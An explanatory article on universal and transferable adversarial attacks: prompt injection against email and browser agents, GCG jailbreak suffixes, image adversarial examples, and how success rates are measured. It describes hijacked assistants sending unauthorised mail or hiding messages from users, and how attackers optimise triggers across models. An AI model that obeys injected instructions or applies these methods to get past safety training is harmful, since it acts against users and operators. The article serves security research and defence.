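# Universal and transferable adversarial inputs and the security of AI agents

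## What universal and transferable adversarial inputs are

An adversarial input is text, an image or other data that someone designs to make an AI model behave in ways its operator did not intend. Some adversarial inputs are universal, meaning they work across many prompts, tasks or contexts on the same model, and some are transferable, meaning they work on a model other than the one they were built against. Both properties matter to security researchers because companies now give AI models access to email accounts, files, web browsers and payment systems, where a model may read text from strangers and act on it. Researchers disagree about how often attacks have these properties, and therefore about how many systems one attack could affect.

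OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on the company's own browser assistant. An automated attacker that OpenAI had trained to look for weaknesses put an email in a user's inbox with an instruction to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked the assistant to write an out-of-office reply, it opened the email, treated the instruction as genuine, and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

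In this demonstration, the attacker had the advantage of rehearsing its emails against a simulation of the assistant it was going to attack. An outsider sending the same email probably could not tell which company's model runs the recipient's assistant. She also could not tell whether the recipient would next ask for a summary of unread mail, a reply to a colleague or a search for an old invoice. Her email therefore has to be transferable enough to work on a model she can't identify and universal enough to work with a request she can't predict.

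### How an agent comes to obey an email

An agent is a language model that calls tools and acts in several steps on a user's behalf. A tool is a function outside the model, such as one that searches an inbox or sends a message. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) describe the usual cycle in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. The model reasons about what to do, picks a tool and fills in its arguments. Software around the model runs the tool and returns the result, which the model reads before taking the next step. For example, an assistant asked to summarise the morning's mail calls the inbox tool and receives the text of every message before writing its summary.

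The model has a single input, a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). Before each step, the software therefore has to join everything into one sequence: the system prompt with the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's earlier steps, and whatever the tools returned. A chat template places markers between these parts to label the source of each, and the markers are tokens too. Nothing else in the architecture separates the stranger's email from the user's request, and the same attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another, processes both.

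SQL injection looks similar. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers learned to prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never executes what came from the form. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent fix. A model only predicts the next token from the text so far. If a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it, that line is part of the same text as the recruiter's instructions. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a helper that a less privileged party can trick into using its privileges for them.

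His argument is about what the architecture can guarantee. Training could still teach a model the distinction fairly well, and developers do train models to rank the system prompt above the user and the user above tool output. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) hid a fake user command in a web page. Most of the models they tested obeyed it in 0–2% of attempts, though one small open model obeyed it in 26%. When they added invented reasoning in the style of each model's own reasoning, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70% on all of the models.

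To find out why, Ye and colleagues built probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They wrapped identical web text in each of five role markers and trained the probes to tell which marker surrounded it. Because the text was identical, the probes could learn only the marker's effect on the activations. The researchers then marked all of a short conversation as user text. Passages in the style of the model's private reasoning still scored 85% on average as reasoning and only 2% as user text, so the model's activations reflected the style of the text more than its marker. A further experiment tested the effect of style on the model's behavior, using harmful chat requests. Rewording the invented reasoning in a neutral style, while keeping its argument, reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 10%. Because only the style changed, this is stronger evidence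 of cause than the probe results alone.

### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user, and any harm falls on other people or on the operator whose rules the user bypassed. The attack succeeds if the model complies with a forbidden request, and a person or another model has to judge whether an answer counts as compliance.

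In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in data that an agent will read. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for*. Most work on attacks at the time assumed that the attacker was the user, but in this attack the user is the victim. Once a model retrieves documents, anyone who can write one of those documents can put text in front of the model. An attacker might leave the text on a web page for a search to find, place it in a code repository, or email it to someone whose assistant reads their mail. The paper found that text on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat even when the human reader could not see it. The attack succeeds when the agent calls the tool the attacker intended, with the intended arguments, and software can often check afterwards whether the email was sent or the money was transferred.

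The difference affects which safeguards can help. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in attacking agents. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and a marketing email in the inbox contains an instruction to mark another message, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. The content of the instruction gives a model no reason to refuse, because users routinely mark emails as read. The instruction is harmful only because it came from an email rather than from the user. Competitors usually also had to hide the attack, so that the assistant's final reply gave the user no sign of it. Someone jailbreaking a chatbot has no reason to hide the result from the user, because they are the user.

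A result about jailbreaks is only indirect evidence about attacks on agents. Many of the same techniques appear in both, but a phrase that makes a chatbot answer a request it should refuse may not make an agent fill in a recipient's address correctly.

### Two separate properties

A trigger is a fixed piece of adversarial content that an attacker can place in many different inputs. The attacker builds it against a source model and then tries it on a target model. The attack is direct if the two models are the same and a transfer attack if they differ. Universality describes how varied the situations are in which the trigger works on one model, and transferability describes how varied the models are on which it works. An attack can have either property without the other, as the email case shows.

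| | Works only on the source model | Works on other models too |
|---|---|---|
| **Works for one task** | The email hijacks one model's assistant, and only when the user asks for an out-of-office reply | The email hijacks assistants on several models, and only when the user asks for an out-of-office reply |
| **Works for many tasks** | The email hijacks one model's assistant whatever the user asks | The email hijacks assistants on several models whatever the user asks |

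All four combinations are worth worrying about, because attackers sometimes know the model or the request in advance. If a company announces which model its assistant uses, the input doesn't have to work on other models, and if an accounts department runs the same request over every incoming invoice, it doesn't have to work with many different requests.

Experiments also show that universality and transferability can occur separately. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained a "soft prompt", a series of numbers fed directly into the model in place of words, to make one model comply with a wide range of harmful requests. It had almost no effect on other models. Conversely, strings that Hofer and colleagues built for a single task on a small Qwen model also hijacked larger Qwen models on that task.

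A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a lineage, such as Qwen, Llama, Claude or GPT. Transfer within a family is a weaker result than transfer between families. Universality also has degrees. For example, a trigger may work on new requests to an email assistant but fail when the agent is booking travel.

### What the attacker is trying to maximise

Researchers write the attack as an optimisation problem. In the notation of Hofer and colleagues, $x_{\text{fixed}}$ is everything in the agent's context that the attacker cannot change: the system prompt, the user's request and the tool definitions. The attacker's text is $x_{\text{adv}}$, and the function $C$ puts it where it will appear, for instance in the body of an email. The target output is $y^{*}$. For a model with parameters $\theta$, an attacker with one case in mind looks for the text that makes the target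 output most probable:

$$x_{\text{adv}}^{*}=\arg\max_{x_{\text{adv}}}\;P_{\theta}\big(y^{*}\mid C(x_{\text{fixed}},x_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

A universal attack uses the same text in $k$ different contexts, each with its own target output, and adds up the probabilities:

$$x_{\text{adv}}^{*}=\arg\max_{x_{\text{adv}}}\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}P_{\theta}\big(y^{*(i)}\mid C(x_{\text{fixed}}^{(i)},x_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

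One text can work in contexts with different tools and different requests. Hofer and colleagues attribute this to the context already holding most of what the attack needs, including the names of the tools and how to call them. The trigger only has to steer the model towards using that information. An attacker may not even need to know a tool's exact name. In *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), a contest run by Microsoft and others, contestants attacked a simulated email assistant without being told exactly what its email tool was called. One successful message read like a note from a harried colleague, who asked for a confirmation email and referred to the tool without naming it.

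To aim at several models at once, the attacker adds a second sum, over models with parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m$:

$$x_{\text{adv}}^{*}=\arg\max_{x_{\text{adv}}}\;\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{k}P_{\theta_j}\big(y^{*(i)}\mid C(x_{\text{fixed}}^{(i)},x_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

This follows the approach of Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, who searched for suffixes on small open models and found that some also worked on commercial chatbots. In practice they minimised a sum of losses, where each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the trigger reaches its target. An attacker who wants a trigger to work in many contexts will prefer this to adding up the probabilities. For example, if one trigger reaches its target with probability 0.9 in one context and 0.001 in another, and a second trigger reaches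 it with probability 0.4 in both, the first has the higher total probability, 0.901 against 0.8. But the second has a much lower total loss, about 1.8 against 7.0, because the loss becomes very large when the probability is close to zero.

An attacker can optimise a trigger only over the contexts and models she has. Success on these does not prove that the trigger is universal or transferable in the sense that matters to a defender, because it may fail on requests outside the first sum or models outside the second. A careful study therefore tests universality on tasks, and transfer on models, that it kept out of the search.

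The target output is also often a proxy for the action the attacker wants. Automated attacks tend to target a sentence in which the model agrees to act, because an exact tool call is long and one wrong character can break it. The model may agree and then get the call wrong, so a high score on the objective does not guarantee a working attack.

To search for an adversarial input, a program can swap tokens one at a time and keep the swaps that help. This produces an optimised string, usually unreadable to people. A person or another language model can instead write and revise ordinary sentences, which produces a plain-language attack. Both methods have the same goal, though people who write injections by hand rarely think of it in mathematical terms.

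### What the attacker can see

White-box access means having the model's weights and gradients. A gradient shows how small changes to the input would alter the output, so an attacker can use it to search for a better string. Developers have white-box access to their own models, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model. Black-box access means only being able to send the model inputs and read the outputs, as a paying customer does. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses slightly different definitions for machine learning in general. Its white-box attacker also knows the training data, and it calls intermediate cases "gray-box".

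Transfer lets an attacker target a closed model without seeing its weights. She uses gradients to find an adversarial input on an open model, then sends that input to the closed one. NIST uses "transferability" for exactly this technique. A wider sense, covering any attack that carries over from one model to another, is more useful for agents because plain-language attacks can also transfer, and they may have been written without gradients.

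Hofer and colleagues point out that knowledge of the situation is separate from access to the model. An attacker might know the exact request and the file names, or only that the target is some kind of email assistant. Competitions differ a good deal in how much they reveal to contestants. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, contestants saw the whole conversation up to the point of injection and knew the exact action they had to cause, which is more than most real attackers would know. Contestants in LLMail-Inject could not read the assistant's output, but the organisers told them which stages of the attack had worked. That feedback was enough to make their attacks adaptive, meaning that the attacker revises them in response to how the particular target or defence behaves. In its purest form, a transfer attack is instead sent once to a system the attacker has never tried.

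### Why success rates are hard to compare

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its stated goal. Studies differ over what an attempt is. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much can hang on this. If a single try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $K$ independent tries succeeds is

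$$1-(1-p)^{K}$$

If each attempt has a success probability $p$ of 1%, the chance that at least one of $K = 392$ independent attempts succeeds is 98%. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison of jailbreaks, in which a new method got credit if any of 392 responses to a prompt was harmful, while its rival had one response per prompt. The new method scored 89% and the rival 31%, but these scores don't show which attack is better. A similar difference can appear within one study. Against GPT-5, Hofer and colleagues' best universal attack succeeded in 4.7% of individual trials but broke 30% of the test cases at least once over four independent attempts.

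Judges make mistakes, too, and a small error rate distorts results most when true success is rare. Suppose an attack works on a new model 1% of the time, and the judge recognises every real success but wrongly passes 5% of the failures. The measured success rate will be about 6%. A reader would conclude that the attack transfers modestly, though most of the measured successes would be the judge's errors. Automatic checks of what the agent did reduce this risk, which is one reason to give more weight to results from agent test environments than to results from a language model grading text.

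Transfer rates are also hard to compare with ordinary success rates, because transfer studies often start from attacks that have already worked on some model. Suppose attackers send 1,000 different emails to model A and 20 succeed, a success rate of 2%. A researcher then tries those 20 emails on model B, where 8 succeed, and reports a transfer rate of 40%. The 40% is a conditional probability, the chance that an email works on B given that it worked on A, whereas the 2% is calculated over all 1,000 emails, including the 980 that failed. The two figures therefore don't show that B is twenty times as weak as A. If the researcher reran the 20 emails on A, perhaps 12 would succeed, since a model's output varies from run to run, and A's rate on those emails would be 60%.

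Results from a competition run by Dziemian and colleagues follow this pattern. Competitors succeeded in 8,648 of roughly 272,000 attempts, with rates between 0.5% and 8.5% depending on the model. When the organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 53%. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model on both measures, but its rate was still five times as high on the rerun. The competition rates reflect how often competitors failed while looking for an attack that worked. Someone who already had a stock of proven attacks could expect a success rate closer to those in the rerun.

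Reported success rates can differ in what counts as success as well as in the denominator. Of about 371,000 submissions in the main phase of LLMail-Inject, fewer than 1% succeeded end to end, meaning that the assistant retrieved the email, the defences missed it, and the assistant called the email tool with the right contents. About 11% got the assistant to call the tool, whether or not the rest of the attack worked. When Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed collected attacks on other models, they counted unauthorised tool calls and found rates of 58% for GPT-4o and 22.8% for GPT-5. They also proposed a measure that doesn't depend on the number of failed attempts, which is the share of teams that eventually solved a level among those that tried it. On the level where the attacker had to steal a figure from another email, about 17% of teams got past GPT-4o-mini with every defence switched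 on.

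## The view that transfer reveals a weakness shared by many models

Some researchers think that models from different companies share a flaw, which could explain how one email might hijack assistants built on several of them. Developers train their models in similar ways on similar text, so the models probably make similar mistakes, and an attacker who finds a mistake in a model she can inspect may well have found one that also exists in models she can't. Zou and colleagues, whose attack on commercial chatbots made this view prominent, suggested that some transfer may be expected between language models trained on similar sources. The idea began earlier, with image classifiers.

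### Image classifiers

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "ostrich", to a picture. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a classifier give the wrong label by changing the pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice. To test whether such changes exploited accidents of one network's training, they split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves and trained networks on each half. Digits altered to fool a network from the first half fooled the network from the second half only 5–6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When the researchers made the alterations somewhat larger, the rate rose to 43% for two networks of the same design and 22% for two of different designs, while the rate for noise stayed below 3%. Networks trained on different halves had no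 training images in common, so the weakness could not have come from particular pictures.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a reason. They argued that neural networks behave much like linear models, which multiply each pixel by a weight and add up the results. Suppose an attacker changes each of $n$ pixels by $\epsilon$, always in the direction that raises the score, and the weights have average size $m$. The score then rises by

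$$\epsilon m n$$

Small changes to hundreds of pixels can add up to a large change in a model's output. Whether each pixel should be made lighter or darker depends on the model's weights. Models trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights, so a change that misleads one will often mislead another. When a deep network and a much simpler one both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Combining the predictions of twelve networks gave little protection, since altered digits built against just one of them still produced an error rate of 87.9%.

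Transfer also occurs between models that are not neural networks. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) altered digits to fool logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and found that a decision tree misclassified 87% of them, although it works very differently. But the rates varied widely, and a neural network misclassified between 1% and 38% of the digits altered to fool other kinds of model.

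In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, from the same year, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used transfer to attack commercial services. They sent images to a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind and used the labels it returned to train an imitation, which they could inspect freely. Of the altered images they built against the imitation, 84% also fooled the original. Similar attacks on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google succeeded 96% and 89% of the time.

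All of these attacks needed a new alteration for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single faint pattern that would change the label a network gave to most photographs. Their program went through a set of images and, whenever the current pattern failed on one, added the smallest change that would make it succeed, while keeping the whole pattern faint. On photographs the program had not used, the patterns changed between 78% and 94% of labels, depending on the network. They then tried each pattern on five other networks, where it changed between 39% and 74% of labels. They called the patterns "doubly universal" because they worked across both images and networks.

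Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, built patterns against three networks at once. These patterns worked about as well on two of the networks as patterns built for each alone, but worse on the third, where the error rate was 50% instead of 67%.

The main limitation of this evidence, when applied to agents, is that most of the experiments counted any wrong label as a success. An attacker who wants an assistant to forward a particular file needs one particular mistake. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, reports that attacks aiming for any mistake transfer easily, while attacks aiming for a chosen label usually fail to produce that label on another model. The image results are therefore good evidence that models share weaknesses, but much weaker evidence that an attacker can use them to control a model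 she has never seen.

### Triggers for language models

Text is harder to attack than images because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) addressed this in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* by using gradients to estimate which replacement words would most help the attack. They searched for short triggers that would work when added to any input, and tested them on three kinds of model.

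One kind of model judged whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers built one-word triggers against two such models without using a third in the search. The third model recognised 91% of the sentences that did follow before the attack, and 1% or less when any of the five best triggers was added. The researchers traced much of this drop to the training examples, which people had written. Certain words appeared mostly in sentences that contradicted the sentence they were paired with, and the models had learned to rely on those words. All three models were trained on the same examples, so they shared this reliance.

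Another kind answered questions about a paragraph, and here the researchers counted a success only if the model gave exactly the answer they had chosen. This is closer to what an attacker needs from an agent. The triggers transferred much less evenly:

| Type of question | Source model | Target with a different architecture | Target with different word representations | Target that also reads characters |
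|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |
| Who | 48.3% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| When | 44.0% | 20.8% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| Where | 46.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 9.4% |

Wallace and colleagues improved most of the transfer rates by building the triggers against two copies of the source model, trained from different random starting points. They concluded that the original triggers had partly overfitted to the source model, relying on its peculiarities as well as on weaknesses it shared with other models.

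The remaining experiment was on GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. A trigger built against a small version made it produce explicitly racist text in 63% of samples, and the same trigger made a version three times as large do so in 58%. This shows that a trigger can transfer to a larger model in the same family, but not whether it can transfer between families.

Models that learn from the same data might share weaknesses that other models lack. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, tested this with two film-review classifiers trained on different collections of reviews. Triggers built against either one reduced the other's accuracy by 18% to 34%. People judged 44% of the texts containing these triggers to be natural, compared with 23% for triggers from an older method and 83% for real text.

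### The attack on commercial chatbots

By 2023 the most widely used language models were chatbots that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Earlier automated attacks had mostly failed to overcome this training, and people were writing jailbreaks by hand. Zou and colleagues instead searched for a universal suffix, a string that a user could append to any harmful request to make the model comply.

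The search's target was the opening words of a reply that agrees to help and restates the request. A model that has started to agree will usually carry on, because it predicts each new token from the text so far. A complete harmful answer would have been a poor target, because many different answers would serve the attacker and each would fit only one request.

The search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), replaces one token of the suffix at each step. There are too many possible replacements to test them all, so the program uses the gradient to estimate how much each would reduce the loss. These estimates are unreliable because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large one, so the program uses them only to make a shortlist. It then runs the model on a random sample from the shortlist to measure the true loss of each candidate, keeps the best,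 and repeats the process from the new suffix.

An earlier method, AutoPrompt, was almost the same as GCG, except that it chose which position in the suffix to change before looking for replacements, while GCG considers all positions at once. This made a surprisingly large difference on Llama-2, an open chatbot from Meta, where AutoPrompt's universal suffix worked on 35% of requests not used in the search and GCG's worked on 84%.

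The researchers summed the loss over 25 harmful requests and either two or four open models. They brought the requests in gradually, adding a new one only when the suffix worked on those already included. Two suffixes came from searches on two sizes of Vicuna, an open chatbot, and another came from a search that added two sizes of Guanaco, a second open chatbot. They then tried the suffixes on 388 new requests to five commercial models:

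| Text added to the harmful request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A plain instruction to start by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two suffixes built on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
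| Three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Success if any of the suffixes worked | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

Developers replaced all five models long ago, so the figures are weak evidence of how vulnerable a current chatbot is. The figures were striking at the time because the researchers had used no information from inside the commercial models. The Center for AI Safety, where some of the researchers worked, wrote in its newsletter that existing safeguards were "almost useless" against the attack.

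The results in the table are more mixed. The attack almost completely failed on Claude 2. The bottom row also favors the attacker, because it allows several attempts at each request. The figures for PaLM-2 favor the attacker even more, because the researchers sampled eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful. The rows for single suffixes better indicate what one message would achieve. Against GPT-4, the suffix built on four models succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 13% for a plain instruction to agree.

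The most serious doubt, which Zou and colleagues raised themselves, is that the high success rate on GPT-3.5 may reflect Vicuna's link to that model more than a weakness common to all chatbots. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which made it partly an imitation of GPT-3.5, and work on images had already shown that attacks transfer unusually well between a model and its imitation. This link can't explain all of the results, since the suffixes also worked on Google's PaLM-2. The near-total failure on Claude 2 is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic's chat interface appeared to filter some requests before they reached the model.

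Some transfer also disappeared if the search ran too long. In the first half of one run, success on the commercial models rose as the loss on the open models fell. Later, the loss kept falling slowly, but success declined. This resembles the overfitting that Wallace and colleagues found, and suggests that a suffix can exploit both weaknesses shared by many models and peculiarities of its source models.

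### The argument from the attacker's costs

People who hold this view worry mainly that transfer makes attacks easier. A conventional attacker has to study each target, and the target may notice. If models share weaknesses, the attacker can skip most of that work.

Attackers can test candidate inputs on open models for free, limited only by their computing power. The attack by Zou and colleagues is the best evidence for this part of the argument, because they built their suffixes entirely on open models and the suffixes worked on closed ones. The attacks on image services are weaker evidence, because those attackers first had to build an imitation of the target model by querying it for labels.

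The victim also can't see the attacker's preparation. Papernot, Jha and colleagues warned that an attacker who sends a service very many queries is easy to detect, and they designed much of their method to keep the number down. The attacks on Amazon and Google in their companion paper took 800 queries each. An attacker using GCG on open models doesn't need to query the target while searching for suffixes. She may still need to query it afterwards, because she doesn't know which suffixes will work best. Joining three together, for example, made the attack much more successful against GPT-3.5 but less successful against PaLM-2. She can try them all on a chatbot, but may get no reply to learn from if her target is a stranger's email assistant.

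Universality and transfer then let the attacker spread the cost of the search over many victims. Wallace and colleagues made this argument in 2019, adding that anyone could use a published trigger, including people who could never have found it. Suppose the search costs $C$, delivering the attack costs $c$ per victim, and the attack reaches $N$ victims and succeeds on a share $p$ of them. The cost of each success is

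$$\frac{C/N + c}{p}$$

An email might cost $1,000 to develop and almost nothing to send. If it reaches 100,000 assistants and works on 1% of them, each success costs $1. If it works on only one model family, used by a tenth of those assistants, and succeeds 1% of the time there, each success costs $10. An email written for one particular person might cost $200 and work half the time, which comes to $400 per success. These figures are invented, but they show why low transfer rates don't reassure people who hold this view. An attacker who will take any victim can tolerate failing 99 times in 100. The reasoning doesn't apply to an attacker who wants one particular company's files, because that attacker has only one target and a 1% success rate is close to useless.

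In the experiments, suffixes worked on hundreds of new requests, which is evidence that one string can serve many purposes. Separate results on several companies' models suggest that one string can also work on many products. Both findings come from jailbreaks, so they are only indirect evidence about agents.

Finally, the view implies that a company can fix its own product and leave everyone else's exposed. When many programs use the same faulty software, its maintainers can repair it once and distribute the repair, but models that share a weakness have no common component to repair. Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar result in networks that classify images of digits. Training a network on altered images cut its error rate on such images from 89% to 18%, but images built against the newly trained network still caused errors 41% of the time on the original network.

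Even a company that repairs its own model may not be safe for long. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a classifier on images containing their patterns, then ran their search again. The new pattern they found changed 76% of the classifier's labels, compared with 94% before retraining. The evidence for chatbots is thinner. Zou and colleagues noted that companies could often patch handwritten jailbreaks quite easily, whereas an automated search can produce replacements. They warned the companies before publishing, and *Fast Company* reported that this gave the companies time to block the published strings but not such attacks in general. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, shared new strings for ChatGPT and Bard with *Wired* and said, "We have thousands of these." This is good evidence that blocking individual strings is a poor defence, but it doesn't show how well the new strings would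 have worked against a model retrained to resist the whole method.

### What the view predicts

The view doesn't require every attack to transfer, only that models share enough weaknesses to matter for security. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found that two models shared a significant fraction of the directions in which an attacker could change an input to cause an error. They also found cases without any transfer, and concluded that it might be possible to defend a model against transferred attacks even if direct attacks still worked on it.

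If many models share a weakness, triggers built on open models should also work on models from unrelated developers, including models that did not learn from each other's outputs. These triggers should succeed clearly more often than the same request with no trigger, and the result should hold when other researchers repeat the experiment with different models. Meade and colleagues later tried this with little success. Searching with more varied source models should also produce triggers that work better on new targets, because a trigger that works on all the source models can rely less on any one model's peculiarities. The results from 2023 are ambiguous on this point. Adding Guanaco raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 3% to 38% but was associated with a slightly lower rate on GPT-4.

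On this view, newer models should remain vulnerable to new triggers even after developers have trained them against older ones. Zou and colleagues acknowledged that their own results showed the opposite trend, with GPT-4 more resistant than GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 more resistant than Claude 1. They thought Vicuna's link to ChatGPT might make this trend misleading, and proposed building open imitations of Claude and GPT-4 to test whether attacks developed on those imitations transfer better. If they do, and attacks from unrelated models still fail, then models inherit the weakness from each other rather than all having it.

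The prediction for agents is stronger. The same hidden text should make assistants from different developers take the same attacker-chosen action, such as sending a file to the attacker's address, while working on requests the attacker did not foresee.

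## The view that triggers mostly stay within one model or family

If all chatbots shared a weakness, a trigger that exploits it should work on most of them. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tried triggers on 13 open models and found that they usually worked on only a few. "Universal" in the title means transferring to every model. Meade and colleagues dropped "not universal" from the title when they published the study in a journal in 2025. The change suits their argument that GCG, the search method of Zou and colleagues, doesn't reliably find transferable triggers. They never claimed that such triggers can't exist.

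They call a search method unreliable if most runs fail to produce a good trigger, and transfer inconsistent if triggers built on one set of source models fail on most other models. Both descriptions can be true even if an occasional trigger works on many models.

### The experiments on open models

Meade and colleagues began by repeating the searches from 2023. They used three sets of source models: Vicuna-7B (seven billion parameters) alone, two sizes of Vicuna, and two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco. They ran three searches on each set because GCG makes random choices, so searches on the same models produce different triggers. Every search used 25 harmful requests from a subset that other researchers had picked for variety. The full collection is repetitive, with 25 requests that contain the word "bomb".

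They then added each trigger to the same 25 requests and sent them to other models. This favoured the attack, since the trigger had to cope with a new model but not with new requests. Their measure was the increase in the attack success rate (ASR) over the same request with no trigger, counting any decrease as zero:

$$\Delta\text{ASR}=\max\left(0,\ \text{ASR}_{\text{with trigger}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{without trigger}}\right)$$

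The subtraction matters because some models give harmful answers even without a trigger. Koala-7B, for example, did so for 32% of the requests, so a useless trigger would have had a success rate of 32% without the subtraction.

The mean increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-beta. None of these models answered the requests without a trigger, and the judge rated none of their replies with a trigger as harmful (225 per model, from nine triggers and 25 requests). Some triggers worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B.

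Nine triggers is a small sample. If a quarter of all searches produced a trigger that worked on Llama2-7B-Chat, nine searches would still produce no such trigger about 8% of the time. The result is good evidence that most triggers from these sources don't transfer to that model, but a substantial minority might.

Vicuna and Guanaco may have been poor sources because they are easy to attack, so Meade and colleagues also built triggers on six models that were harder to attack. They used each model alone and also three pairs from the same family, again running three searches for each. None of these nine sets produced triggers that transferred consistently. Triggers built on Llama2-7B-Chat didn't reliably work on Llama2-13B-Chat, or vice versa.

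The triggers' failure to transfer between the two Llama2 models is weaker evidence about families than it seems, because the triggers often failed on their own source models. Those built on Llama2-13B-Chat raised the attack success rate on that model by an average of four percentage points. A trigger that barely works on its source can't be expected to work on another model. The researchers stopped every search after 24 hours, and some had not found a working trigger by then. They argued that an average attacker would have less computing power than they did, but a well-funded one would have more.

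Later studies found more transfer within families. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) describes attacks on models trained to resist prompt injection. The attackers guided their search for a suffix with checkpoints, which are copies of the source model saved at intervals during that training. A suffix built this way on one Llama model succeeded 63.9% of the time on another, though the two had different versions of the defence. Suffixes built on Mistral and Qwen models never worked on the Llama target, and neither did an ordinary GCG suffix built on the Llama source. When Hofer and colleagues tested GCG strings on agents, the strings succeeded roughly 25–36% of the time within the Qwen family and less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results fit the view that triggers stay within a family better than the view that they stay within a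 single model.

### Preference training and fine-tuning

The six models that were harder to attack were the two Gemma, two Llama2 and two Starling models. Their developers had used preference training, in which a model learns to favour whichever of several alternative answers people or another model prefer. The other seven had learned to refuse solely by imitating example answers during fine-tuning. Triggers transferred much more often to these seven, except for OpenChat-3.5-7B.

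Meade and colleagues took the base version of Llama2-7B, before any safety training, and fine-tuned it on replies written by Llama2-7B-Chat. Across five sets of harmful requests, the resulting imitation gave harmful answers 0.2% of the time, compared with 0% for Llama2-7B-Chat. But GCG jailbroke the imitation within the first few steps of the search, while searches against Llama2-7B-Chat were slow and often failed. Both models came from the same base, so the difference arose in later training.

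This is strong evidence that a model can learn to refuse without learning to resist attacks, but weaker evidence that preference training provides the resistance. The developers of the preference-trained models may also have used more or better safety examples, and another of the fine-tuned models had only 2,000 such examples. More recent results are consistent with this but don't establish the cause. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that GCG succeeded on 5% of requests when aimed directly at Llama-3-8B and 77% when aimed at a Mistral model, and attributes the difference to Meta's preference training.

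Universality is also distinct from transfer, since these triggers were fairly universal on their source models but failed on most others. On the fine-tuned models, a trigger that worked on the 25 requests used in the search also tended to work on new requests, including ones about quite different subjects such as hate speech. The effect was smaller on one set of requests, Q-Harm, but that set includes at least one harmless question, about which country the Dutch live in, where a trigger has no refusal to overcome.

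Commercial models fit the contrast less well. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on preferences, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Vicuna's training on ChatGPT conversations could explain the transfer to GPT-3.5. The GPT-4 result is hard to interpret because OpenAI could have patched the model or added filters since 2023, so the researchers put little weight on either result.

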